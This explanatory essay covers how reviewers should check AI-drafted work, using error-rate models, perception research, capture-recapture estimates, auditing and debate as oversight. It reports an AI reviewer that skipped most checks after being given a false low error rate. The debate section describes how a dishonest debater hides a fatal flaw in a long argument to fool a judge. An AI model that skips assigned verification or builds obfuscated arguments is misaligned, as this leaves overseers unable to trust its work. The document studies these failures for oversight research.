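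An error that she finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs someone c minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with probability of roughly q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is higher than

q† = κ / (c − R).

Above that rate, she should continue until another minute of checking would save only a minute on average. This happens after

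V* = κ × ln(q / q†) minutes.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes up ten hours. The threshold q† is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error before checking | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 55% | 20.9 minutes | 0.85% |

A better AI model saves this reviewer time, but it makes her finished work more accurate only once the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. Making errors quicker to find both saves time and improves accuracy. For drafts with a 10% error rate, if links to the right page of each source halved κ, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the share of finished drafts with an error would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%.

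The model simplifies by allowing at most one serious error per draft and no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer would eventually find any error, but most of the programmers who missed the unchecked negative quantity missed it again when they took a second look. Lijo shows that the formula for the best checking time fails if the chance of detection doesn't grow with time in the way the model assumes.

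Working down a list is one such case. At the pace of Krishna's raters, checking the forty-item brief takes just under half an hour, and a single error is equally likely to turn up in any minute, so the reviewer should check either everything or nothing. If a missed error wastes ten hours, a full check is worthwhile whenever more than about 5% of briefs contain an error, and the forty-item brief easily meets that condition. If a missed error wasted only 40 minutes, a full check would not be worth the time.

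### Trusting the draft too much

These calculations depend on the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do, then by Lijo's formula she checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5% of her finished drafts contain an error instead of 0.85%. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors outweigh this, leaving a net loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes.

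A reviewer must check many drafts to establish that drafts no longer need checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from financial reports published after the model's training data was collected. Some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and checking a whole draft took nine lookups. It was instructed to count each lookup as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

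In one part of the experiment, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and none in 29 of the 40 reviews. As a result, 22.5% of all the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

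The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed the error only when it never looked at such a line. The misses were therefore failures to check rather than failures to recognise errors. In another part of the experiment, the reviewer had only one lookup and found the planted error in 32% of the flawed drafts, whereas a random lookup would have exposed it about 15% of the time. This suggests that informed choices can beat random spot checks, although there were only 25 drafts.

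Lijo cautions that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, since it tested one model, which was following instructions that spelled out the costs. A study of consultants that Lijo reanalyses shows a similar pattern. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because an error in an experiment matters little to them, and the published data fit both explanations.

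### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 visual search study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the same effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

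*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before they reported one, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. The true shift in this evidence threshold may be smaller than the average suggests, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

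A higher threshold for reporting errors can be sensible. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.8 who checked 50 of the forty-item briefs and caught 93% of their 40 errors would also object to about 180 correct items. If she raised her threshold until she caught only 70%, she would find nine fewer errors but make only about 22 mistaken objections. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed error does.

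Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. This may be compatible with Caruso's results, because a person who answers "nothing here" without really looking will report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, much like someone who has become more cautious.

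The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether each answer was right, but this also increased false alarms. A manager could try something similar by occasionally giving reviewers briefs with many planted errors, but should expect more mistaken objections too.

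It is uncertain how far these results apply to text. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2–5% of images, which is close to the 2% error rate in the forty-item brief. But a reviewer who compares a figure with its source needs little judgement, because the two either match or don't. The threshold probably matters more when she has to decide whether a source supports a claim.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but reviewers rarely get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way when one category became rare, and began counting borderline cases as part of it. A reviewer who almost never sees a serious error may begin to object to trivial ones.

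### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

If two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer caught six of the first reviewer's 12, so she seems to catch about half. If her 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20 in all. Together they found 16 different errors, which leaves about four that neither has seen.

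The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in 1975. If the two reviewers find a and b errors and share c of them, the estimated total is

a × b / c.

The formula follows from the reviewers' detection rates, p and q. With e errors, a is roughly pe and b is roughly qe. If the reviewers notice errors independently, c is roughly pqe, so ab/c is roughly e. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that under independence the estimate is usually close to the truth when there are many errors. It is unstable when there are only a few. If the reviewers in the example had found five errors in common, the estimate of unseen errors would have been seven, and with seven in common, it would have been two.

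Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. The same results could have come from a text with 30 errors, of which 20 are fairly visible and ten are invisible to both reviewers. If one reviewer catches 60% of the visible errors and the other catches 50%, they will find 12 and 10 on average and share six. The formula again gives 20, because it effectively counts only the errors these reviewers can find, but 14 errors remain unseen instead of four. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer focuses on numbers and the other on citations, because they will then share few errors even if they have found nearly all of them.

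Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of it in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, using reviews by software professionals at NASA in 1994 and 1995. The reviewed documents described what a program should do, and the researchers knew of defects found while people wrote or used the documents. Most estimates were too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With four or five, the best versions typically missed the true number of defects by 5–16%.

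Most work gets fewer than four reviewers, but a rough estimate of the number of defects may be enough to decide whether to review something again. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe a document with 30 defects, of which the reviewers have found 20. An estimate of 24 is 20% too low, so the reviewers appear to have found 83% of the defects when they have found 67%. If the organisation requires only 57%, it still makes the right decision. In simulations with two reviewers, a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers led to better decisions than never reviewing anything twice, although the simulated reviewers had only the blind spots that the researchers gave them.

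The same problem arises when a developer replaces two human reviewers with several AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

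Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind would help little, because the result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People had disagreed about many of these questions, and models may share fewer errors on questions with clearer answers. Still, agreement between AI reviewers is weak evidence that they have found every error.

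### How financial auditors divide their checking

Auditors of company accounts also have too many entries to check one by one, and they combine two kinds of test. In an analytical procedure, the auditor uses other information to estimate a total and investigates if the recorded total differs too much from the estimate. In a test of details, the auditor compares selected entries with evidence such as invoices, contracts or bank statements.

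A landlord with 200 flats, each let for £1,000 a month and occupied 95% of the time, should receive about £2.28 million a year. If the accounts show £2.6 million, an auditor asks why. This comparison takes a few minutes and can expose a large error spread over thousands of entries. But it won't reveal one rent payment that a clerk recorded twice, or two large errors that cancel out.

Tests of details can catch such errors, but only in the entries that the auditor selects. If the accounts contain 2,400 rent payments and she checks 50 at random, she has about a 2% chance of picking any particular wrong one, so auditors often give large entries a higher chance of selection. They also test in both directions. An auditor can find false entries by starting from the accounts, but to find missing ones she has to start from something else, such as the leases, and look for the matching entries.

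In an analytical procedure, an auditor judges whether a total is plausible, much as a gist-level reviewer does. But she also uses separate information to calculate the expected figure and sets a limit on the gap she will accept without an explanation. A reviewer of the forty-item brief could do the same with the infection rate. If the hospital's rate had stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% for years, a figure of 3.1% would stand out, but a wrong figure of 1.4% would not, so the reviewer would still have to compare the most important figures with their sources.

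### One flaw in a long argument

Spot checks are weakest when a conclusion depends on a very long chain of steps and an error in any one of them could make it wrong. This is a serious problem for debate as a method of oversight. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

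In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Any single step the judge picks will almost certainly be sound. If there is one flaw in 1,000 steps, a judge who checks 50 at random will find it 5% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number, RSA-2048, which mathematicians know is not prime but which is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and offers two supporting claims: it has none below some value X, and it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but to know which one, the honest debater would need to know something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater can divide each claim again in the same way. (They add that this particular trick would probably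 not fool a judge in practice, and that their physics examples are more realistic.)

A dishonest debater builds an argument like this by repeatedly adding a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many rounds, the argument rests on several false claims that sound reasonable, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

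A judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about the physics questions, and each had about 30 parts when less than half complete. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part. With 99% confidence in each part and independent errors, the judge would have only a 74% chance of being right about all 30.

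Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. Spot checks are useful in the second case. If a conclusion based on 1,000 steps fails only when at least 100 of them are wrong, a judge who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding a flaw in a bad argument. If one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail, the chance is 3%. They also point out that debate is unnecessary when there is enough computing power to check every step, since each side can write out its whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check all of it.

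Researchers have since tried to change the rules of debate so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves results for debates in which both sides have limited computing power and the judge does far less work than either. These results require a record of the reasoning that people could verify and that is manageable in length. The paper leaves open whether debate can work without such a record.

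*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has one side, the prover, break its claim into smaller claims and the other, the estimator, state how likely each is to be true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. A prover that does not know where the factors are has no good reason to dispute either number, so the estimator no longer has to say which claim is false.

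The guarantee that an honest prover can win assumes stability, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Without stability, an honest prover may be unable to establish a true argument, though an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. The honest physics arguments might well be unstable, since in one of them the largest disagreement about any single part was between roughly 100% and 96%.
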